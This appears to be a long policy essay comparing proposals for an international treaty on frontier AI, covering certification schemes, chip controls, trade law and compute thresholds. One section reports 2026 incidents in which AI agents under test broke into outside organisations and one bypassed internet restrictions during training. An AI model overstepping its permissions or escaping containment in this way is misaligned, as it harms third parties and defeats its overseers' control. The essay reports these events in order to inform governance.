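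Støre compared this institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

At the launch the call had 22 signatures, from leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries and the President of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen. The countries included Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the first signatories. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that another country had joined by the next day. By the end of October, more than 30 leaders had endorsed the call.

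Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) pointed out that the call does not create an agency or a testing regime and does not set the thresholds. Garekar described it as a demand for binding oversight by governments, but its text asks UN members only to "explore" the institution. It also leaves open who would make testing mandatory, who counts as a qualified evaluator, and whether states would have any duty beyond attending a meeting once a model crossed a threshold. This vagueness probably helped attract governments as different as Norway's and Kazakhstan's, which have yet to show that they agree on a particular rule.

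AlgorithmWatch, the Berlin campaign group that had also criticised the Council of Europe convention, objected to prioritising a worldwide agreement. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, said one would take years while companies carried on undisturbed. According to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he wanted governments to enforce existing European law and laws against hacking now, with prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions. Governments can do this while they negotiate, and prosecutions would show negotiators which rules work. But European law gives other countries' regulators no right to know what a developer is training.

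### Certifying a state's regulation

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose a way to put pressure on states that regulate badly. An International AI Organisation would judge governments, not companies. Their scheme excludes military and intelligence systems, on the grounds that arms control will be slower and harder. It would work in this order:

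1. The organisation and national regulators agree on minimum standards for AI companies, data centres and the regulators themselves.
2. Each state puts the standards into its own law. It might, for example, require a licence for any model trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and make the developer describe the planned training, data and hardware in advance.
3. The organisation checks whether the state has passed the law and can reliably enforce it. If so, it certifies the state.
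4. Certified states ban imports of AI products if any part of the supply chain lies in an uncertified state.
5. They also refuse to export advanced chips and other inputs to uncertified states.

Suppose Aland has a certificate and Boria does not. A company in Aland builds an accounting program on a model that a Borian company trained. Other certified states would refuse the program even though the Aland company obeyed every law in Aland. This would give the Aland company a reason to change suppliers and Boria's developers a reason to ask their government for better regulation.

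Trager and colleagues took the idea from industries where it already works. The US Federal Aviation Administration checks whether other countries' regulators meet the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization, and it can bar a country's airlines if the regulator does not. China recognises foreign flight crew licences on a similar condition. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, assesses how well governments achieve 11 outcomes and puts governments that perform poorly on a grey or black list.

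National regulators would deal with the developers, so foreign inspectors would not need to see company secrets. Trager and colleagues consider this an advantage over an agency like the IAEA, which some states are believed to have used to learn about nuclear technology. States with little expertise could ask the organisation to monitor companies for them. But a government eager to protect its leading developer could show the certifiers a good law and a well-staffed office while overlooking the company's violations. Flag states had the same conflict of interest in policing pollution from their tankers.

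States might also fail to impose the trade bans, since each would rather leave the dispute to others. The proposal therefore includes a stricter version in which a state loses its own certificate if its law does not restrict trade with uncertified states. Enforcement then becomes the default, and governments that want to avoid it have to organise a change in the rules. But if a large market left, others might follow, and the scheme could revert to its weaker version or collapse.

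Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 review of treaties, led by Steven Hoffman, as evidence for trade measures. The review found that most treaties had failed to produce their intended effects, but that those with enforcement linked to trade or finance were much more likely to succeed. This finding is encouraging but not conclusive, because governments may attach trade clauses mainly to treaties they already intend to keep.

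The import ban would be much harder to enforce on software than on aircraft. An airline cannot hide its country of registration, but a customs officer cannot reliably tell which model a program's maker used. If a developer in an uncertified state published its model's weights, anyone could build the model into a product without disclosing it. Certified states would have to rely on companies' records, audits and penalties for false declarations. Export controls on chips avoid this problem because chips are physical goods.

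A few countries could start the scheme without a treaty by writing the conditions into their own trade laws, and admit others later. However, a club without the United States would have to refuse models from most of the leading developers, which would immediately hurt its members' businesses. The United States has no federal law on frontier AI to submit for certification, and California cannot commit the governments of the other 49 states.

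### From national compute rules to a chip agreement

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, arrives at a similar bargain in smaller steps. He begins with four duties that governments had started to place on developers, and describes how each might become stricter:

| Early duty | Possible later duty |
|---|---|
| Notify the government of a large training run | Submit a case that the run is safe, then obtain approval before it starts |
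| Describe the protection of the model's weights | Meet set security levels, up to protection against foreign states |
| Report large data centres and foreign cloud jobs | Send usage reports, then admit inspectors |
| Share the results of safety tests | Let regulators decide on release after independent tests |

One way to produce the usage reports is to send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip busy with an undeclared training run may fail to answer in time. The auditor learns that the chip was in use but nothing about the work it was doing.

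An international agency would then harmonise and monitor these national regimes. It could grow out of the network of national AI safety institutes, first by running joint evaluations, then by agreeing on safeguards at the AI summits, and eventually by trying out inspections. Finally, a Secure Chips Agreement, which Belfield compares to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, would bar exports of the most advanced chips to states without a certified regime. The first step would be to register each chip under its own number and check who holds it.

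He also describes a joint project in which the United States and its allies would train frontier models at secure sites. This would leave fewer sites to inspect, though China would presumably treat the project as a rival's programme.

Belfield's case for using chips depends on the small number of companies involved. He expected international rules to concern five to ten large developers. Many steps in making AI chips involve only one to three companies, while the goods that nuclear exporters control have between six and 59 makers each. He acknowledges that the plan would be much less useful if developers could progress without continually increasing their computing power, or could spread training across many sites.

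Two developments since 2024 have weakened the plan. The American duties in his first steps came largely from an executive order that President Trump has since rescinded. China has also become less interested in American chips. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said in November 2026 that Chinese companies had placed few orders for the H200, the best American chip they can buy under licence, because China is building its own chip industry. He added that this industry is probably many years behind, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported. If Bessent is right, denying chips would still slow China, but offering them would not persuade it to accept inspections.

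### Pooling the middle powers' markets

In October 2026 Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr proposed that middle powers act without waiting for the United States or China. According to *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), PYMNTS's summary of their commentary, countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members would make access to their combined markets conditional on independent audits and testing before release. They would also share testing facilities and set up a common system for monitoring incidents.

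The safety condition for market access would apply to companies, so an American developer could comply even if its government didn't join the treaty. The EU's AI Act already works this way for a single market. If a larger group of countries set the condition, leaving their markets would be more expensive for a developer than complying, much as American port rules made tanker owners prefer one standard.

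| Proposal | Who must meet the standard | What outsiders lose |
|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | The state | Sales of AI products to certified states, and imports of chips |
| Belfield | The state | Imports of advanced chips |
| LaForge and Orr | The company | Sales in the pooled markets |

Conditions on market access do not cover a company's in-house use of its models, so a company could use its most dangerous model internally and offer the pool a weaker one with thorough safety documentation. The pool could require an audit of the whole company before it can sell anything, but a developer might find that too intrusive and leave the market.

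The members would also have to stay together. In November 2026, India, Japan and South Korea joined an American-led declaration on AI supply chains. So did Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, whose leaders had signed the Finnish-Norwegian call. UA.News' *US and nine countries sign AI supply chain security declaration* reported that Germany, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to follow. The declaration does not stop these governments from regulating AI, but countries that depend on American chips and models will hesitate to shut out American companies, and Washington could offer individual members better terms if they left the pool.

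### Trade law and the way a product is made

All these proposals would let a state refuse a product because of how it was made or how the maker's country regulates. World trade law generally forbids import bans and requires governments to treat foreign goods no worse than "like" domestic ones, with exceptions for purposes such as health and conservation. Two disputes over fishing tested whether a rule about how goods are produced can fit these exceptions.

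The first dispute concerned tuna. In the eastern Pacific, crews caught tuna by setting nets around the dolphins that swim above them, and many dolphins drowned. The United States banned tuna from countries whose fleets killed dolphins at more than 1.25 times the American rate. Mexico complained, and in 1991 a panel ruled in its favour under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the treaty that preceded the World Trade Organization (WTO) and is now part of its law. The panel reasoned that tuna is the same product however a crew catches it, and that a country could not use GATT's exceptions to impose its conservation policy abroad. A second panel also ruled against the United States in 1994. GATT members adopted neither panel's report, so neither became binding.

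The panel also objected that Mexico could not know its limit in advance, because the limit depended on how many dolphins American crews killed in the same period. An AI rule that compared each foreign model with the latest domestic one would have the same flaw.

The second dispute concerned a rule closer to certification. American law banned shrimp imports from countries that the US government had not certified as protecting sea turtles from drowning in nets. American boats had to fit a device that lets turtles escape. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained to the WTO, and in 1998 its Appellate Body held that a rule of this kind could qualify for the conservation exception, even though it made trade depend on the exporting country's policy.

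The United States still lost because it had applied the rule unfairly. It required other countries to adopt essentially the same programme as its own, whatever their local conditions. It negotiated seriously with some countries in the Americas but not with the complainants, and gave Caribbean countries three years to adapt but others only four months. It also refused shrimp from boats that used the device if their country was not certified. The United States then changed how it applied the law, accepting other programmes that worked equally well and continuing to seek an agreement. Malaysia challenged the ban again, and in 2001 the Appellate Body upheld it.

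A state can therefore sometimes refuse a product because of how it was made, if the rule serves an accepted purpose and the state applies it even-handedly. Certifiers of AI regulation should accept different laws that achieve the same result, give every country similar notice, explain refusals and keep negotiating with those they exclude. The ruling on compliant boats is a particular problem for Trager's scheme, which would shut out even a careful developer if its government was lax. Exempting companies that pass an independent audit would make the scheme easier to defend, but would reduce the pressure on their governments. Companies are already judged individually under LaForge and Orr's proposal.

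Turtles counted as an exhaustible natural resource, but a state restricting imports for AI safety would have to rely on the exception for measures "necessary" to protect human life or health. A complainant could argue that a less restrictive measure, such as testing at the border, would work as well. The importing state could reply that tests do not show how a developer guarded the weights. Governments could also invoke the national security exception, which they normally use for export controls, but a WTO panel ruled in 2019 that they do not have sole authority to interpret it.

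AI sold as an online service falls under the WTO's agreement on services, where a country's duties depend heavily on which markets it has promised to open. An AI treaty would help settle disputes between its members but would not remove the trade rights of countries outside it, as Europe learned when it relied on the Cartagena Protocol in a trade dispute.

The legal risk may matter less than retaliation. The WTO's Appellate Body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States blocked new appointments. A government that loses before a panel can therefore often leave the dispute unresolved by appealing. An exporting country with a large market can also threaten tariffs without waiting for a ruling.

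### Washington, Beijing and Brussels

The United States opposes global governance of AI, citing its lead in the technology. Trump told the UN in September that Washington would resist any "globalist scheme of control", and said after meeting President Xi Jinping, "I would rather not integrate because we're leading by a lot", as The Irish Times reported. Bessent calls that lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. On this view, a treaty would slow the country best able to protect others, while rivals might cheat. The argument is stronger against an unverifiable limit on training than against shared incident reports, and the administration has accepted a channel with China for reporting incidents.

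China favours a UN framework. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council in September that states should form "a consensus-based global governance framework at an early date". Xi has presented China as a supporter of open-source AI and developing countries' access to it. However, China did not sign the Finnish-Norwegian call. Fu also criticised exclusive technology clubs that force countries to choose sides. China would probably welcome talks on a UN convention, where consensus would let it block rules it disliked, but would probably oppose a certification scheme that withheld chips.

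The clearest sign of the EU's position is von der Leyen's signature on the call, which is consistent with the testing and incident reports that EU law requires. Her signature does not commit the member states. Germany, Spain and several others signed for themselves, but France did not sign at the launch. The Commission would need a mandate from EU governments to negotiate a treaty, as it did for the Council of Europe convention.

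### November 2026

France organised its own statement, the Paris call for AI safety and security, which governments and companies endorsed on 9 November. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* counted six governments, including Canada, Finland, France and Norway, and ten companies, including Anthropic, Mistral and OpenAI. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* also listed Japan among the governments. The companies agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down in an emergency.

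The American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta had not signed the statement. The French announcement gave no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law and technology researcher at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the text but that it would not work without regulators to follow it up. The most useful part of the statement may be its planned public repository of risk assessments in a standard format, which would let governments compare developers before they agree on any rule.

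The United States and China agreed in September to hold a regular dialogue on AI. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House said the next exchange would take place "by November 2026", and the Chinese State Council said "in November 2026". On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

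Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should be launched without human involvement. Xi's reported statement was more general. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), citing the state news agency Xinhua, reported him as saying that the two countries should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. The same day, Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported that the details of the incident channel were still to be settled. AsiaOne's account of the summit does not mention a separate session of the dialogue. The two presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

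Neither government softened its wider position. Trump told the other leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and would not allow it, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese users rent in other countries. These controls are the strongest trade measure now in use on AI, but they are based on who the buyer is. China could not get them lifted by regulating its developers better, so the controls give it no incentive to improve its regulation.

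The UN's own process is less ambitious. Its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva in July, where a new scientific panel published a preliminary report (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026, *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*). António Guterres, who welcomed the Finnish-Norwegian call, is about to step down as Secretary-General, so his successor will decide how hard to push for an institution.

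Geneva will also host the next AI summit, in June 2027. As of late November, little was publicly known about its agenda. LaForge and Orr want middle powers to arrive with a common safety programme and clear limits that no developer may cross. Britain plans to put AI at the centre of its G20 presidency the same year, and on 12 November it agreed with Norway to look for ways their international initiatives could reinforce each other, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*.

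## Regulating the model or its making: the cases compared

Most proposals for a frontier AI treaty contain some rules about models and some about how developers make them, but they differ in which kind they rely on more. Negotiators on matches, CFCs and tankers faced a similar choice and reached different answers. Six tests help explain why: where the harm arises, how many actors officials must watch, what inspectors can observe, how much legitimate use the rule prevents, how easily the activity can move beyond the rule's reach, and how quickly the rule's trigger becomes outdated.

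| Case and main rule | Where harm arises | Whom officials watch | What they can observe | Legitimate use lost | How the activity moves | How fast the trigger ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches: ban on an ingredient | Mostly in the factory | Factories and importers | Phosphorus in the match | Little, once a substitute existed | To factories abroad | Hardly at all |
| CFCs: limits on output and supply | In the atmosphere, after use | About 15 producers | Reported tonnage; gas in the air | Little, once substitutes existed | Smuggling and hidden plants | Slowly |
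| Tankers: required equipment | At sea | Ships that must enter ports | Tanks and pipes, but seldom discharges | Some cargo space | To lenient flag states | Slowly |
| Modified crops: breeding method | In fields and food, if at all | Developers and exporters | Foreign genes, but not every edit | Useful crops arrive late or never | To growers outside the treaty | Badly, once gene editing arrived |
| Tobacco: limits on demand | When people smoke | Companies, shops and public places | Packets, prices and advertisements | Little that regulators wish to protect | Smuggling | Slowly, apart from new products |
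| Landmines: ban on an object | In war and for years after | Armies and arms makers | Mines in stores and in the ground | No civilian use | To states outside the treaty | Hardly at all |
| Plastics: no agreed rule | In production, use and waste | Polymer plants, manufacturers and waste handlers | Tonnes of polymer; products on sale | Potentially a great deal | To producers outside the treaty | Slowly |

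Where a harm arises is a poor guide to where a rule should apply. White phosphorus injured workers in match factories, but a ban on matches containing it protected them better than factory rules had. Governments controlled CFCs at the chemical plants that made them, although the damage occurred long after the chemicals had left. Both rules worked where officials had few actors to watch and something reliable to measure. Oil pollution rules fit the same pattern once governments began to inspect tanks as well as look for slicks.

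A rule that is easy to check can still fail if the activity moves elsewhere. A few large companies make most of the world's cigarettes, so officials could probably have monitored a cap on their output. But smokers would have bought from smugglers instead.

Triggers based on physical facts have lasted longest. A match either contains white phosphorus or does not, and no inventor can change how much ozone a tonne of CFC-11 destroys. Europe instead based its trigger for genetically modified crops on laboratory methods, and 22 years later scientists published a method that fitted the trigger badly.

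Seven cases are too few to prove any of this, and they differ in other ways. The treaties on matches and CFCs are the clearest successes, but both times industry also had a substitute to sell. Without one, either treaty might have failed regardless of what its negotiators chose to regulate.

### Plastics and the dispute over a cap

The talks on plastics show how hard it is to agree on a production cap for something with thousands of legitimate uses. Work on the treaty began in 2022 with a two-year timetable, according to CNA's *Plastic treaty talks chair sees deal possible in March* (2026). Some governments want to limit the output of primary polymers, the raw plastic used in everything from bottles to medical tubing, while others want to focus on products and waste.

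At the end of 2024, a working text of the plastics treaty contained several options for a cap, including a global target of cutting polymer production to "sustainable levels". It also included a possible ban on certain plastic products, as Resource Recycling (2024) reported. Talks in Geneva in August 2025 ended without a treaty, and the chair resigned that November. The American government has changed its position several times but now opposes caps, as do American plastic makers, according to Resource Recycling (2026). By contrast, 14 Pacific island states said at informal talks in September that they wanted the treaty to cover the full life of plastics, including production (Anews' *Bangkok talks seek to bridge divisions over global plastics treaty* (2026)).

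The new chair, Julio Cordano, has since circulated a revised text that would exclude raw polymer production from the treaty's scope. Some of the wording is bracketed as unsettled. The remaining product rules are loose. Each country would take "appropriate measures" on design, and a clause on products with added microplastics would apply only where a country considered them a risk. These details come from *A Gut Punch*, a statement by the American campaign group Ocean Conservancy, which calls the text a disgrace and says most countries want real cuts. KSL's *Plastics treaty chair seeks common ground as countries divided over plastic-production limits* reports that governments were still divided over production limits in early December. Heads of delegation will meet again in January 2027, and formal negotiations resume in Nairobi in March.

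Officials could measure polymer output under a cap at least as easily as they measured CFCs. But no substitute can replace plastic in all its uses, and a cap would shrink the industry without offering it a new market. A limit on the total output of a general-purpose material gives every industry that depends on it a reason to object, though this does not show that production rules in general cannot succeed. A national ceiling on computing power would probably meet the same resistance, whereas a rule that applied only to the largest training runs would affect almost no computer users.

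The revised scope clause should also worry AI negotiators. If governments exclude production to get a treaty signed, they may need an amendment to include it later, and the states that wanted the exclusion can refuse. The Council of Europe's AI convention already has a similar exception for research.

### The case for rules on making a model

A frontier model can harm outsiders before anyone releases it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that three of its models, one of them internal, breached three organisations during tests. Harmful software from one model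 ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In September, OpenAI stopped a training run after an agent in it reached an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

None of these agents was working for a customer. A treaty that applied only once a model was released would not have covered the September training run or Anthropic's internal model. The known damage was limited, so the incidents are poor evidence of how likely a catastrophe is, but they weaken the argument that governments can safely wait for a finished product.

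Once a developer has published a model's weights, an order like the one against Fable 5 cannot recall them. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, puts the weights of the leading open models at about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. He adds that a state that deleted a dangerous model might be unable to prove to its rivals that no copies remained.

Barnett works at MIRI and wants governments to keep the option of stopping AI development, but people who do not share that aim can accept his point about copies. In *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*, Wallsten (2026) doubts that restrictions on access or development will hold, but he too says that the spread of published weights cannot be undone.

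Regulating training also leaves fewer sites to watch than regulating the finished model. Barnett estimates that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while a few chips are enough to run it. Inspectors can therefore concentrate on large data centres before training, but once a dangerous model exists, they may have to look for it on almost any small group of chips.

### The case for rules on the model and its uses

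A limit on training stops good uses along with bad ones. Wallsten calls AI "omni-use" because the same model can help with medical research, plan deliveries or assist a weapons designer. A user can switch between these tasks in a single conversation. If governments prevent the training of a model that would have helped develop drugs, patients may have to wait until those drugs can be developed another way.

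The harm a model does also depends on who has access to it, which safeguards surround it and what else it can control, and nobody can settle these before training. A model that finds software flaws may help a hospital repair its network or help a criminal break into it. Rules on release and use can take these circumstances into account, for example by allowing a model in a supervised laboratory but not as a public download.

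Developers can also make a model more capable after its main training, and a threshold on initial training can miss this. Fine-tuning, for example, typically takes less than 1 per cent of the original training computation, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). A product rule can cover the improved model, but only if it requires someone to retest it.

Product rules depend on such tests, which can miss dangerous abilities. If the treaty's duties applied only to models that had proved dangerous, developers would also have a reason not to look for danger.

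### How long a compute threshold lasts

A training compute threshold has a different weakness, since it becomes less strict as training methods improve. Suppose training a model with some dangerous ability takes 10²⁶ FLOP today and a treaty controls every run above 10²⁵ FLOP, which leaves a tenfold margin. If the compute needed falls by a factor of *r* each year, the margin disappears when *r*ᵗ = 10, which takes *t* = 1 ÷ log₁₀ *r* years.

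Nobody knows *r* with any precision. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that Anson Ho and others studied 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computation needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months. That is a fall by a factor of about 2.7 a year, usually rounded to three. The 95 per cent confidence interval is 4.5 to 14.3 months, or an annual fall by a factor of 1.8 to 6.4, so a sixfold fall is near the fast end. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho, Denain and colleagues later put many tests on one scale and got higher estimates, which they consider broadly consistent with earlier work.

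These studies started from long historical trends. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) used models from 2023 to 2025 to estimate how quickly the training compute needed to match an existing level of capability falls. The median across capability levels was a 16-fold fall each year. An average using the author's own weights for the levels was 60-fold. The author expected a fall of about 20-fold the following year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200.

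The research group Epoch AI collected estimates ranging from 1.1 to 300 times a year. Its best guess, in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, is ten times a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50.

| Yearly fall in the computation needed | Time until a tenfold margin is gone |
|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 years |
| 6 times | 1.3 years |
| 10 times | 1.0 year |
| 16 times | 0.8 years |
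| 60 times | 0.6 years |

All of these rates may be unreliable. Companies often keep their training computation secret, so researchers have to estimate it. A few models may determine a whole trend. Developers can also tune a model to do well on the tests used to measure capability. Better training data may account for more of the progress than better algorithms do.

Some improvements may also help large training runs more than small ones. Epoch AI cites an experiment in which a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP but 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If this pattern holds, runs below a treaty's threshold would gain less than the table implies, and the threshold would stay effective for longer. But the experiment used far less computation than training any frontier model, so negotiators should not rely on it.

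Even the slowest rate in the table is fast compared with treaty procedures. The parties to the tobacco treaty meet every two years. In that time, the computation needed would fall 9-fold at the slowest rate and 256-fold at a rate of 16-fold a year. Adjustments to the ozone treaty normally take effect six months after formal notice, and in that time the computation needed would fall fourfold at the 16-fold rate.

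A fixed threshold also becomes too broad. As chips get cheaper, more ordinary companies will train models above it, many of them well behind the frontier. Officials would have more harmless models to examine, while some dangerous ones would fall below the threshold. Lowering it would catch those dangerous models but add even more harmless ones. Barnett expects limits on computation to stop working altogether if one consumer graphics chip ever becomes enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

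### Regulating the developer as a whole

Governments could avoid much of this by regulating the organisation that builds the models. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue for this in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. Ball later joined the White House science office. Their sample law covers any person or organisation that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The $1 billion figure is illustrative.

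American regulators approve drugs one at a time because a pill does not change after it leaves the factory, but they supervise large financial institutions as organisations because a failure in a bank's procedures can quickly make a safe product risky. AI developers resemble banks in this respect, since they keep changing their models and the software around them.

Supervising the whole company would cover risks that no single model creates. A developer might run hundreds of small models together, each trained below the threshold. It might own a skilled autonomous model and a weaker one with dangerous biological knowledge, which could be more dangerous together than apart. Or a spy might steal a valuable training method without accessing a model.

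The approach also avoids some awkward definitions. Regulators who count training computation have to decide whether to include failed runs, or the computation used to generate training data. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024, beat many larger models at mathematics and coding but almost certainly used less than 10²⁶ operations. Regulators who require disclosures for each new model also have to decide when an updated model counts as new. A company-wide rule could require regular reports on any major new abilities, whichever model has them.

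A company could try to escape regulation by dividing its spending among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and that only five to ten American firms are at the frontier, so the split would be obvious. This is a good answer within one country. Under a treaty, the subsidiaries might be in different countries, and each government would see only part of the accounts. The parties would need a shared rule on common control and a duty to exchange financial records.

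They take more seriously the objection that dangerous abilities may spread to developers far behind the frontier, whom the trigger would not cover. They expect rules for the leading companies to remain necessary in that case but admit they have no very good answer for the rest. The erosion estimates strengthen this objection because they suggest that a small developer might match a frontier model's abilities within a few years.

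Money is also harder to compare across borders than computation. Salaries and electricity prices differ, a government may supply data centres for free, and secret military programmes have no public accounts. Wallsten notes that some Chinese start-ups have attracted attention for strong models at low reported cost, and a spending trigger might miss them.

A hybrid, in which training a large model triggers duties for the whole company, would suit a treaty better because inspectors could use evidence from chips and data centres even if they could not trust the company's accounts. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest imposing such duties on any developer that has trained a model above 10²⁶ FLOP or spent at least $100 million on the computation for one. California's law already works somewhat like this, with a revenue test for most of its duties.

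### Lessons from five security agreements

The parties must be able to check whichever trigger they choose. In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) studied five agreements on technologies with both peaceful and military uses: the IAEA's nuclear inspections, the START treaties between Washington and Moscow, the chemical and biological weapons conventions, and the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which states coordinate export controls.

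The chemical and biological weapons conventions are the most useful comparison. Both ban a whole category of weapon, but only the chemical convention has inspectors. The Soviet Union joined the biological convention and still ran a secret weapons programme with over 50,000 staff until 1991. Western governments learned its scale from two defectors. Wasil and colleagues conclude that an AI agreement would need strong verification too, possibly including permanent monitoring and inspections at short notice.

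But inspections can reveal secrets. In 2001 the United States rejected a plan to add verification to the Biological Weapons Convention. According to Wasil and colleagues, it feared for companies' confidential information and doubted that inspectors would find hidden sites. A government that wanted to protect its AI developers could make both arguments, so the parties would need ways to prove compliance without revealing model weights or training techniques.

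Voting rules affect whether a treaty can keep up with technology. Wassenaar's members decide by consensus, and Russia has used this to obstruct updates to the lists of controlled goods. An AI treaty that required consensus to lower a compute threshold would have the same problem, and the threshold would lose its effect much sooner than Wassenaar's lists do. The IAEA gives leading states extra weight without a general veto by reserving 13 of its board's 35 seats for countries with advanced nuclear technology.

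The chemical convention also has a better rule on surprise inspections than MIRI's draft, which lets the United States and China each block a visit. Under the convention, a party cannot refuse a surprise inspection, and only a three-quarters vote of the 41-member executive council can stop one.

Wasil and colleagues also recommend expert technical staff and, for countries that join, a share in the benefits of safe AI, since the nuclear and chemical agencies both support peaceful uses of their technologies. Neither agency can punish a serious violator by itself. Syria kept using chemical weapons after joining the convention in 2013, and Russian vetoes protected it in the UN Security Council.

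These lessons come from a small, selected group of agreements, and the paper does not test how much each design feature contributed. Good inspection rules also cannot keep an unwilling government in a treaty. Russia and the United States had inspected each other's sites for decades, but Russia halted New START inspections in 2022 and suspended its participation the next year over Western support for Ukraine.

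### How a treaty could combine the rules

The treaty could begin with developers, covering any organisation, public or private, that had trained a model using more than a set amount of computation or spent more than a set sum. Each would have to protect its weights and methods, contain its systems during training and testing, and report serious incidents, whether or not it had released the model. These duties would apply to break-ins like those of 2026, but not to most companies that merely use AI. Governments would have to accept the same duties for their own laboratories, because otherwise a state could avoid them by moving a dangerous project into a ministry. That will be hard to negotiate.

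Individual training runs would need a separate, lower threshold, above which the developer would notify the authorities before starting. The parties could make this threshold fall to a third of its level each year unless a large majority voted to stop the reduction, much as the ozone treaty made its final cut in CFCs automatic.

If the computation needed for a dangerous ability fell sixfold a year, this rule would extend a tenfold margin from 1.3 years to 3.3. If it fell 16-fold, the margin would last only 1.4 years under the rule, so the parties would still need an emergency procedure. The falling threshold would also cover more developers every year, which is acceptable only if the duty attached to it is light, such as a short notice and a standard set of tests rather than a licence for every run.

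The test results would determine when stricter duties apply. Developers would test a model before using it widely inside the company, again before release, and after any change that greatly increased its abilities. The standard should be strictest for publishing weights, because nobody can reverse that decision. A company that keeps a model on its own servers could have more freedom, provided it can shut the model down quickly. Most rules on particular uses could stay in national law, since national courts and regulators already deal with fraud, medical devices and discrimination.

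Governments would still have to decide whether to prohibit the largest training runs outright. Notice and testing may be enough if dangerous abilities appear gradually and developers can contain them. If a single run could produce a model that escapes control, the parties would need a limit on the size of training runs that no developer may exceed without their approval. Governments cannot resolve this question by studying the earlier treaties, because the answer depends on how dangerous the next models will be.

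The hardest developer to regulate would be a small one that improves a published model on rented chips. Its spending and training runs might fall below the thresholds, and it might never release the result. Cloud companies could check their customers and report suspicious work, but a developer with its own chips would avoid those checks. The best protection would be to test models thoroughly before anyone publishes their weights.
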